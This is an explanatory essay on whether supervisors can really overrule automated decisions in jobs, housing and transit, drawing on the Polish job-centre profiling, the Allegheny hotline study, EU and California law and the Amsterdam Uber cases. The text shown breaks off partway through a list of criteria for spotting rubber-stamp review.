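# Formal and practical power to overrule automated decisions in workplaces, housing and transit

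## What a supervisor needs in order to overrule software

Employers, landlords, transit operators and public agencies use software to assign work, set rents, screen applicants and run trains. In many of these systems, a person has the formal right to override the software, which means replacing, stopping or reversing its decision or recommendation. That person is the supervisor, who may be a shift manager, a property manager, a train operator or a reviewer at a desk. The affected person is the worker, tenant, applicant or passenger whom the decision concerns. The right to override does little for the affected person if the supervisor has no time to look at the case, cannot see what the software got wrong, or expects trouble for disagreeing with it.

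From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Polish job centres took unemployed people through an on-screen questionnaire. One question asked about the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 ready-made answers. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas for HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the program added up points for 24 pieces of data and placed each person in one of three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. The clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics in *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, indicate that clerks refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly they lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their superiors if someone later questioned it.

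The clerks had a nominal override, which is one that rules, contracts or the interface allow, whether or not anyone can use it. Most of them seem to have lacked a practical override, one that a supervisor has the time, information and protection from reprisal to use when the software is wrong. The designers meant the system only to advise, but HIIG reports that for many clerks the computer was the definitive decision-maker.

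The figure of 1 in 100 is an override rate, the share of the software's decisions or recommendations that supervisors change. A low rate can also mean that the software is usually right. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to describe clerks in Poland who were critical of an algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly. Some worked around it out of sight instead, so the override rate missed part of what they did. Their reluctance varied with policy and with how each office organised its work, which suggests that temperament was only part of the explanation.

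### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is easy where a competitor is nearby. When shoppers who dislike one store go to another, the first store can tell from its falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. Voice takes more effort but provides more information, because a person who complains can explain the fault. Loyalty is the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could leave. Critics added that people may also stay and keep quiet, a possibility Hirschman had neglected.

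A low-exit setting is one that people can leave only at serious loss or risk, such as a job, a home or a moving train. The Polish job centres come close, because registration also brought free public health insurance, and an unemployed person who walked out over a wrong category risked losing it. A viewer who gets a bad film recommendation on a streaming service can simply pick another film. In a low-exit setting, an error that no supervisor corrects continues to affect the person at work, at home or in transit.

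Someone who cannot leave an organisation can only complain. Hirschman thought that people with nowhere else to go would speak up all the more, and that an organisation with captive members could learn to listen to them. Political scientists who later turned his theory into formal models concluded that an organisation has no reason to give way to people who cannot leave. Those models treat politics as a fight over a fixed sum and leave out how people come to organise, so they probably understate what a large group can do. But their conclusion looks closer to the truth when a single tenant or worker complains about a wrong decision without a group's support. Much then depends on whether the supervisor who hears the complaint can change anything.

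### What happens if the supervisor does nothing

Some software only recommends a decision, and nothing happens until the supervisor approves it, so cases she has not read stay undecided. Other software acts unless somebody stops it, so doing nothing counts as approval. A third kind acts at once and she reviews the result later, so overriding it means undoing something that has already happened to somebody. That is possible for a wrongly docked hour of pay, which an employer can restore the following week, but not for an injury.

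Once an organisation switches on the auto-accept setting, software that used to recommend decisions carries them out by itself within set limits, without a human looking at each one.

Engineers and lawyers often speak of a "human in the loop", who takes part in the decision, and a "human on the loop", who watches and steps in when necessary. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to make such terms exact with a tool from the theory of computation. They model the machine as a program that consults a human at certain points. A consultation is real only if different answers leave different sets of possible outputs; if every answer leads to the same set, the human has contributed nothing. The power to halt the program does not count as a real consultation. This gives them three setups:

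- trivial monitoring, where the human can only let the machine proceed or stop it;
- endpoint action, where the machine does its work and the human makes one real choice at the end;
- involved interaction, where machine and human pass the task back and forth, with several real choices along the way.

Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner to illustrate three setups. If the planner shows the driver one route to accept or reject, the setup is trivial monitoring. If it shows several routes to choose from, it is endpoint action, and if the driver also shapes the earlier choices of when and where to travel, it is involved interaction. Software presented as an adviser can therefore leave its supervisor with only a veto. Chiodo and colleagues regard the veto as an important safety role, but they suspect that people who hold only a veto are especially prone to fatigue, over-reliance on the machine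 and a lack of courage to halt it. They infer this from the structure of the setups and from earlier research, and did not test it by observing supervisors in each setup.

### The conditions for a practical override

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and work back to what the overseer must have. They arrive at four conditions, which they hold to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

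- causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation in which she decides;
- self-control: she can decide for any course of action open to her and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to do what her role is for.

On one account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. These qualities all come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

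To overrule software in practice, a supervisor needs authority that takes effect, as well as time, information, competence and freedom from penalty. This list largely overlaps with the four conditions, but it is organized around things that an employer or a software vendor can change.

A supervisor's authority takes effect when their action changes the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to influence the system "pseudo-options". Their examples include stop buttons that do not work and workplaces that ignore the human's actions by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line for no reason. The power a supervisor needs varies with the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while a reviewer of university applications may need only the right to disregard the software's ranking and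 report the fault to its provider.

People seem to notice when they lack the power to overrule software. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about what they felt and is not direct evidence of how many errors they would have caught. But it is consistent with the plausible guess that a supervisor who cannot change the outcome has little reason to study the case.

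Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Suppose software raises 120 flags in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every flag would take 20 hours, so a supervisor who does nothing else can check at most 48 flags, or 40%. If other duties take up half the shift, she can check 20%. With the full shift, she could get through all 120 by spending four minutes on each, but the records would then show 120 reviews even though none was a proper check.

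An employer can reduce the number of cases a supervisor must review by having another tool select those that need human attention, which Sterz and colleagues list among the possible aids to oversight. The supervisor then depends on that selection, and no one sees an error in a case the tool passes over. In some systems, the shortage of time also removes the supervisor's authority, because she may not manage to press the button if she has only a split second to overwrite an output.

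Having too little to do also causes problems. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of self-control. Severe lack of sleep is another of their examples. Self-control is not listed separately among the conditions for a practical override because the employer mostly determines it through the length, pace and variety of the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which reports on workshops where participants helped to design oversight interfaces, also links oversight to working conditions. It adopts the four conditions and adds principles from job design research, on the reasoning that people with satisfying and motivating work are more likely to have the right intentions towards it.

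A supervisor needs to know what the software is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. She needs only enough of this information to recognise an error and choose how to correct it. The order in which she receives the information also matters. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more attentive to whatever agrees with the score. One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the software's output. A related measure is to make them think about the case for some time before they decide. Sterz and colleagues note that this partly counters the effect but makes the system less popular with its users.

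Automation bias is the general tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. When software is nearly always right, supervisors can rationally turn their attention to other tasks, though this is easily mistaken for laziness. If nothing bad happens for a while, it becomes a habit that psychologists have called "learned carelessness". Supervisors are then least attentive to the most reliable systems, including when one of them fails. In a large-scale study of discrimination, Gaudeul found that overseers' decisions moved in the direction that a discriminatory AI suggested, so the effect also occurs outside cockpits and control rooms. However, Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which human operators did find the errors of automated systems, and suggest training people on a system's typical errors in advance to improve their chances of catching them.

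Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their four conditions because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which epistemic access, causal power and self-control already cover. This is sound as a matter of definition, but in practice competence deserves its own entry, because experience takes years to build, whereas an employer can supply a missing file in a minute. How much competence a supervisor needs also depends on the type of override. Chiodo and colleagues observe that a supervisor who must correct the output has to be as capable as the machine at the original task, whereas one who may simply abort it needs only to recognise that something is wrong. Skill can also fade once software does most of the work, a risk that Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) mention in *Crediting Humans*, their study of consumer lending.

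Züger and colleagues also complain that discussions of the human in the loop rarely draw on evidence about actual working conditions. The same is true of the case for most of the conditions above. There are good reasons to think they matter, but how much each one matters in a given office or depot is largely unknown.

### What a penalty does to the decision

Freedom from penalty is the condition that a written procedure is least likely to mention. A small calculation shows how it works; the numbers are illustrative and come from no study. A supervisor gains B from a correct override, loses L from a mistaken one, and spends effort c on any override. If she accepts the software's decision, nothing happens to her. Let p be her confidence that the software is wrong. Overriding is worth her while only if

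p × B − (1 − p) × L − c > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (L + c) / (B + L).

With B = 10, L = 10 and c = 1, she overrides when her confidence that the decision is wrong exceeds 11/20, or 0.55. If the employer punishes mistaken overrides more severely, so that L = 40, the threshold rises to 41/50, or 0.82. Her formal authority, training and screen are unchanged, but she now leaves a decision in place when she is 80% sure that it is wrong. If her confidence is well founded, four out of five people in such cases are subject to an error that she noticed.

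The effort an override takes also matters. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they expect to have no good explanation. If the paperwork raises c from 1 to 5 while L stays at 10, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.75. If B is smaller than c, the threshold is above 1 and she never overrides, however certain she is.

A high threshold also discourages the supervisor from checking cases. Checking takes work, and if no amount of it is likely to raise her confidence above 0.82, she may reasonably skip it. She is then rubber-stamping, which means approving the software's output without an assessment that could have changed it. More time and better information will not fix rubber-stamping when the threshold is the cause.

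Two changes to the example lower the threshold again. The employer could impose a penalty D on her for errors she lets through, making the threshold (L + c) / (B + L + D). With L = 40 and D = 30, it falls from 0.82 to about 0.51. Or she may care about the affected person and count that person's relief as part of her own gain, B. With B = 60 and L = 40, the threshold is 0.41.

Fitting intentions include caring about the affected person, but they are a poor substitute for protection from punishment. A clerk who wants to help but expects her employer to reprimand her for it may have the intentions her role calls for. If she then lets the software's decision stand, the expected reprimand explains her choice better than any flaw in her motives. Sterz and colleagues discuss such pressures, for instance on a hiring manager who must both watch for unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates,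 but they treat them mainly as influences that spoil the overseer's intentions.

Intentions also matter because a supervisor who has the time, information and protection to correct the software can use them to make its decisions worse. The definition of practical override does not account for this. The overseers Gaudeul studied followed a discriminatory AI, and they also overrode a fair one to suit their own discriminatory preferences.

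### Four views of what override is worth

Researchers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about human review. Some think it protects people if the reviewer has real power, and that legal duties of human oversight should ensure she has it. Critics argue that a powerless reviewer makes things worse, because her presence lends the system legitimacy and she takes the blame for its errors. This concern is behind Ben Wagner's criteria for real human agency. Others would restrict overrides because they think supervisors too often replace good decisions with bad ones. Still others think the people affected need their own power to challenge a decision, whatever the supervisor can or will do.

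## The view that human review protects people if the reviewer has real power

Many legislators, regulators and judges treat the power to override automated decisions as a safeguard they can specify and enforce. They know that many reviewers have this power only in name, so they spell out what a reviewer needs, require the organisation that uses the software to provide it, and let courts check whether it did.

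A human reviewer is useful partly because she can catch errors that software makes when its designers did not collect a relevant fact. In the Polish job centres, an unemployed person whose main obstacle to work was missing from the questionnaire could explain it only to the clerk. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the EDPS, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the similar example of a benefits system that has to deal with hardship no document records. The EDPS would like software to identify such cases and pass them to a person, but it warns that software often fails to recognise when it cannot handle a case.

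The other reason is that someone who stands to lose an income or a home is entitled to put their side to a person who can change the decision, even if software made fewer mistakes than people. Erkki Keldo, Estonia's economy minister, argued along these lines in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026), objecting to an algorithm taking away a courier's livelihood when the courier cannot find out why.

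These reasons call for different kinds of review, and an employer could provide one and neglect the other. Catching errors requires a reviewer to look at cases before anybody complains, while listening requires her to be reachable after the decision and able to reopen the case.

### Evidence from a faulty risk score

A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what experienced staff do when a score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline's call workers, who decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on the children and adults involved. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18 on the same scale, the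 tool labelled the investigation mandatory. The call worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a manager's approval.

The fault made the tool read some of its inputs as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They left out cases in which the workers had no choice, such as calls about bodily injury, which the rules required them to investigate. That left 11,802 referrals.

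Although every override needed approval, workers chose not to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that carried the label only because of the fault.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

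The workers took some account of the tool. Before its introduction they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. The visits that followed suggest they picked the right families. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. The workers heard the call themselves, could open the original records and had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. They therefore had the information, time and competence needed to override the tool in practice. Overriding took more work because it required approval, but managers evidently gave approval often.

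However, the study was retrospective, so it could not separate the effect of the records from that of time or experience. It measured correctness against the model's own recalculated score, which is only an estimate of the danger to a child. Even under these favourable conditions, workers investigated more than half of the families the tool had flagged by mistake, and an investigation is a serious intrusion for a family that has done nothing wrong.

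The evidence is also old. The decisions date from 2016 and 2017, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff who started after the tool's introduction would do as well. The tool showed a number without reasons. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the original records. The second effect seems to have been stronger in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS describes. Clinicians chose the right antidepressant less often when they received a wrong treatment recommendation with a simple explanation.

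Other later tests are no more encouraging. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They had the images in front of them, so access to the evidence was not enough to protect them from the AI's errors. In the experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues, 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

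Supporters of human review can answer that employees who put the company first are responding to how the company treats them, which regulators can influence. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by giving one group of supervisors more time or protection than another. The Allegheny County case shows that people can correct software when conditions are good, but it is uncertain how much a law could improve bad results by improving those conditions.

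### What the rules require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

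Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so organisations could avoid it by having a person take part. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance that they revised in 2018. Under that guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a law blog hosted by Leiden University, likewise state that the intervention may not be merely symbolic.

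In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU further limited how companies can avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision. The case concerned Schufa, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding about a contract. A bank employee who signs the refusal does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. Biber's *Judicial Interpretation of the Automated Decision-Making Practices in the EU* discusses the case together with the Amsterdam litigation against Uber. Whether the company that sells a score or the one that uses it really makes the decision was also at issue in the American litigation over CoreLogic's tenant screening. The EDPS similarly recommends, in a paper it does not present as legal interpretation, that organisations treat a system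 as if it acted on its own where staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to a list of high-risk uses, including software for hiring, monitoring and dismissing workers. Under Article 14, companies that build such software must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, employers that use the software must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

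A court could read "support" as including time, but neither article sets a standard for it, and neither protects the overseer from her employer. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, concludes that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. The EU has also postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives employers longer to prepare.

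#### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, comes closest to a full list of what a reviewer needs. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions effectively. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions", and must be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

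The staffing duty deals with time, at least in principle, and the protection from reprisal forbids the penalties that make supervisors reluctant to override.

An overseer may still find the protection hard to use. Under Article 23, if a platform worker establishes facts suggesting that they lost work for using the directive's rights, the platform must prove that it had other grounds. Overseers do not get this help with proof, because the article covers only people who perform platform work. Employers can also discourage overrides without punishing anyone. According to the EDPS, staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) sent out automated debt notices without proper review because management had set volume targets. A court would have to decide whether such a target amounts to adverse treatment.

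Article 11 requires platforms to name a contact person with the authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision with the worker. When a platform suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker may then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

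The deadline for correcting a wrongful decision can pass before the reply to a worker's request for review is due. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but only two weeks from the decision to correct it if it was wrongful. If a driver asks for a review ten days after losing an account, the reply is not due until day 24, although the platform should have corrected a wrongful decision by day 14.

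EU member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to the EUobserver count in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not yet published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late states to court, which is slow but can be expensive for them. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million over its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

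Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, did not consider the delays in implementing the directive especially serious, since several countries had elections. But she warned in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) that the Czech government might use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors. Until the remaining laws are in place, nobody in most of the EU can observe whether overseers behave differently when they have a legal right to override and protection from reprisal.

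#### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could become more exact or more lenient without a new Act.

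California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated decisions at work, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot do so, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision. The employee receives written notice that a human has reviewed the case, with contact details for someone who can provide more information.

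The reviewer's conclusion therefore has a legal effect, which many nominal overrides lack. But the law does not require her to look beyond the data that went into the software's output, though she may also use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. If a faulty scanner recorded that a warehouse worker was idle for two hours, a reviewer who checks the software's conclusion only against the scanner's log will find that they agree and miss the error. The Allegheny workers caught errors because they had other sources to consult. When the state Senate passed an earlier version of the law, Senator Jerry McNerney's office described its requirement as "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), but the final text does not use that phrase.

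SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law or help to enforce it. A reviewer who is punished for refusing to corroborate a dismissal might argue that the ban protects her, but no clause mentions reviewers. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer, although courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

| Rule | Authority | Time | Information | Protection of the reviewer |
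|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and 2018 guidance | Power to change the decision | No standard | All relevant data | None stated |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard or reverse output and stop the system | Possibly within "necessary support" | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | None stated |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Power to override; a human must decide on account closures | Enough staff for effective oversight | Competence and training | Dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
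| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | No standard | No standard | None stated |
| California SB 947 | Employer may not use output that the reviewer rejects | No standard | Data behind the output or other evidence | Unclear |

The most detailed protections apply to the fewest people. Tenants and passengers can use the GDPR or its British counterpart, but the directive covers only platform work, and SB 947 covers only employees who face discipline or dismissal.

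### The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought cases in the Dutch courts that tested the idea of meaningful human involvement. Several worked in Britain, but the companies that ran the apps were based in the Netherlands. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber's systems had detected irregular trips in one case and software for manipulating the driver app in another. The drivers received no further explanation and had no right of appeal.

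In the first ruling, the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had made the decisions solely by automated means and ordered it to reinstate the drivers. But this was a default judgment, because Uber had not appeared to defend itself. A Dutch court grants such a claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded, so the judges did not have to weigh competing accounts of how Uber reviewed its cases. UK Human Rights Blog dates the ruling to 14 April 2021, but the operative part, reproduced in slides on Zwenneblog, is dated 24 February.

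In March 2021, the same court decided another set of cases, in which both companies did appear. Uber explained that its software only signalled possible fraud. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so the drivers had no right to information about the logic of the software. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, points out that the court relied on Uber's description because the drivers had not contested it.

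Ola lost on one point in the same month. Its software deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips that it classed as invalid. The court found that no human took part in those decisions and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind the deductions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said in UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

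The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases, two concerning Uber and one concerning Ola. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the companies' algorithms. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one of the Uber cases concerned how the app matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. Biber lists assigning rides and calculating prices among the processes the court examined as automated decisions.

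The other Uber case concerned the closed accounts, and in it the appeal judges reversed the earlier finding about human review. Uber again relied on its risk team in Kraków, which it said had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's summary, Uber had not shown that this work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". It had given no examples or figures for drivers who were warned and temporarily blocked, then regained access after a person looked into their case.

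The court wanted evidence that Uber's reviewers had ever decided against closing an account, not just a description of the procedure. On paper, the procedure was strong. The AI Act itself requires a check by two people for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features.

Without that evidence, the court treated the decisions as solely automated. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, notes that Article 22 and the right to an explanation therefore applied. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court found that three of the four drivers had been wrongfully refused information, but found insufficient grounds for the fourth.

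Published accounts differ on what the ruling said about trade secrets. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, says the court found that companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. BDK Advokati report the narrower ground that Uber had not argued that a complete refusal was a necessary and proportionate way to protect its secrets. On the narrower reading, a company could still withhold some technical details if it explained the rest.

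In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, after the judgment. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber maintained that a human team had reviewed the decisions and that it had to protect its trade secrets, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

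The penalty ruling came more than two and a half years after the default judgment, and the drivers still had not received an adequate explanation. A right that takes so long to enforce would be of little practical help to a driver who needs next month's income. The Platform Work Directive's two-week deadlines may shorten the wait if platforms meet them.

Another case could extend the test beyond dismissals. According to a document published by De Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, a foundation called WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber in 2026. It alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. No court has accepted these allegations. If one did, Uber could hardly have a person approve every ride, because passengers will wait only moments for a match. Human review would have to apply to the system's rules and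 to disputed cases. Article 10 of the directive takes a similar approach by requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

### When the paperwork shows a review

A company can comply with all these rules on paper by appointing a reviewer, training her, giving her written authority, and recording her name and the time of each decision. If she approves everything, the file looks the same as it would after a careful review. The policy researcher Ben Green argues that oversight requirements can even lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Uber's case shows that the worry is realistic, since the company's description of a two-person investigation satisfied the court in 2021.

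Supporters of the legal approach can cite the appeal in reply. A court can ask for cases in which the reviewer disagreed with the system, and hold it against the company if there are none. Newer laws make this easier. Under Article 21 of the directive, national courts must be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even when confidential. Under SB 947, once an employee shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

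The more flags a reviewer has checked, the more a lack of overrides can prove. Suppose that 5% of a platform's fraud flags are wrong and that a reviewer who looks properly notices half of those errors. She would then override 2.5% of flags. If the errors are independent, the chance that she overrides none of 200 flags is 0.975 to the power of 200, or about 0.6%. A platform that reported 200 reviews and no overrides would therefore need to explain that record. For an employer with ten flags, the chance of no overrides is about 78%, so their absence would prove almost nothing. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the error rate. If only one flag in a thousand were wrong, 200 approvals in a row would be unremarkable.

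A court therefore also needs an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong, for example from a sample of cases re-examined by an outside expert. It can also ask how long each review took, which records the reviewer opened and whether she contacted the worker. Without this evidence, a company could satisfy the judges with a few overrides in unimportant cases. A court can examine these questions only if somebody brings a case. The Uber drivers had support from their union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. A driver without such support might not have reached the appeal.

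## The view that a powerless reviewer makes things worse

In 2021, Uber's description of a two-person fraud check was enough to convince a court that people had made the decisions. Critics of human review think this happens often. An organisation assigns someone to review the software's decisions, she changes few or none of them, and her presence protects the organisation from questions about the software. The affected person may then be worse off than if nobody had claimed to review the case.

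This argument contains three claims that writers often run together:

- reviewers do not correct the software's errors;
- their presence misleads affected people and the public about who decides;
- their presence moves liability and blame away from the organisation that chose the software.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If a benefits office openly tells applicants that its clerks only print the letters, applicants aren't misled, even though the clerks correct no errors. A reviewer who catches half of all errors may still take the blame for the rest.

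The claims also need different evidence. To show that reviewers miss errors, researchers need cases where they know the right answer independently of the software. To show that reviewers mislead people, researchers need to find out what those people believed about the review and what they did as a result, such as deciding not to appeal. The claim about liability depends on who paid, lost a job or faced prosecution after a failure, and on whether the outcome would have differed without a reviewer.

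### How well reviewers catch errors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector software, most of them laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone, and when they cite research on how people use such software, it is usually to express doubts.

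In the studies that Green reviewed, automation bias also made people overlook problems that the software had not flagged. They had trouble judging how accurate a prediction was, so they discounted some good advice and accepted some bad advice. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

The usual remedies did little. Training and explicit instructions to verify the software's output did not eliminate automation bias. Explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. In one experiment, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. These results are a problem for laws such as the AI Act, which rely on overseers to understand the output and stay alert to automation bias.

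The research behind this view has gaps. Green mentions only in passing that staff at the Allegheny County hotline overrode many faulty scores, alongside a study in which wrong outputs made experts' judgements worse. The experiments he cites on how people use predictions date from 1995 to 2021, and some tested lay people or law students on simulated cases. Much of the software produced forecasts or risk scores without fluent written reasons. If simple explanations could make people trust wrong predictions, fluent ones might do so more often, but that would need its own test. The later experiments with radiologists and with recruitment and lending professionals give the critics more support.

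Administrative records are weaker evidence than experiments because they don't show how many automated decisions were wrong. Clerks in the Polish job centres refused just under 1 in 100 of the computed categories. If 1% of the categories were wrong, the clerks could have caught nearly all the errors. If 20% were wrong, they missed at least 95% of them, even if every refusal was justified. The reasons for the low rate support the critics' view more than the rate itself does, because lack of time and fear of superiors would stop a clerk from correcting a category whether errors were common or rare.

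### Signs of quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for systems in which people only rubber-stamp decisions that software has in effect already made. His examples include partly self-driving cars and content moderation at Facebook. A driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control of the car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost 280 metres in the first 10 seconds. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each post, and software decided which posts they saw.

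In the other example, software uses airline records and social media data to identify passengers who may be criminals, and police officers decide whom to search. Wagner thinks officers are highly unlikely to ignore a lead, partly because each search also tests whether the software is looking for the right people. His evidence includes conversations with people who know the practice, so it is suggestive at best.

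Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

- *Time.* The less time the person has for the task, the more likely it is that she is a rubber stamp.
- *Qualification.* The same applies if she lacks the skills for the task.
- *Liability.* The more legal liability she carries for a failure, the more likely it is that the organisation keeps her there to carry it.
- *Support.* Work that is disturbing or demands long concentration calls for psychological and other help, and its absence is a warning sign.
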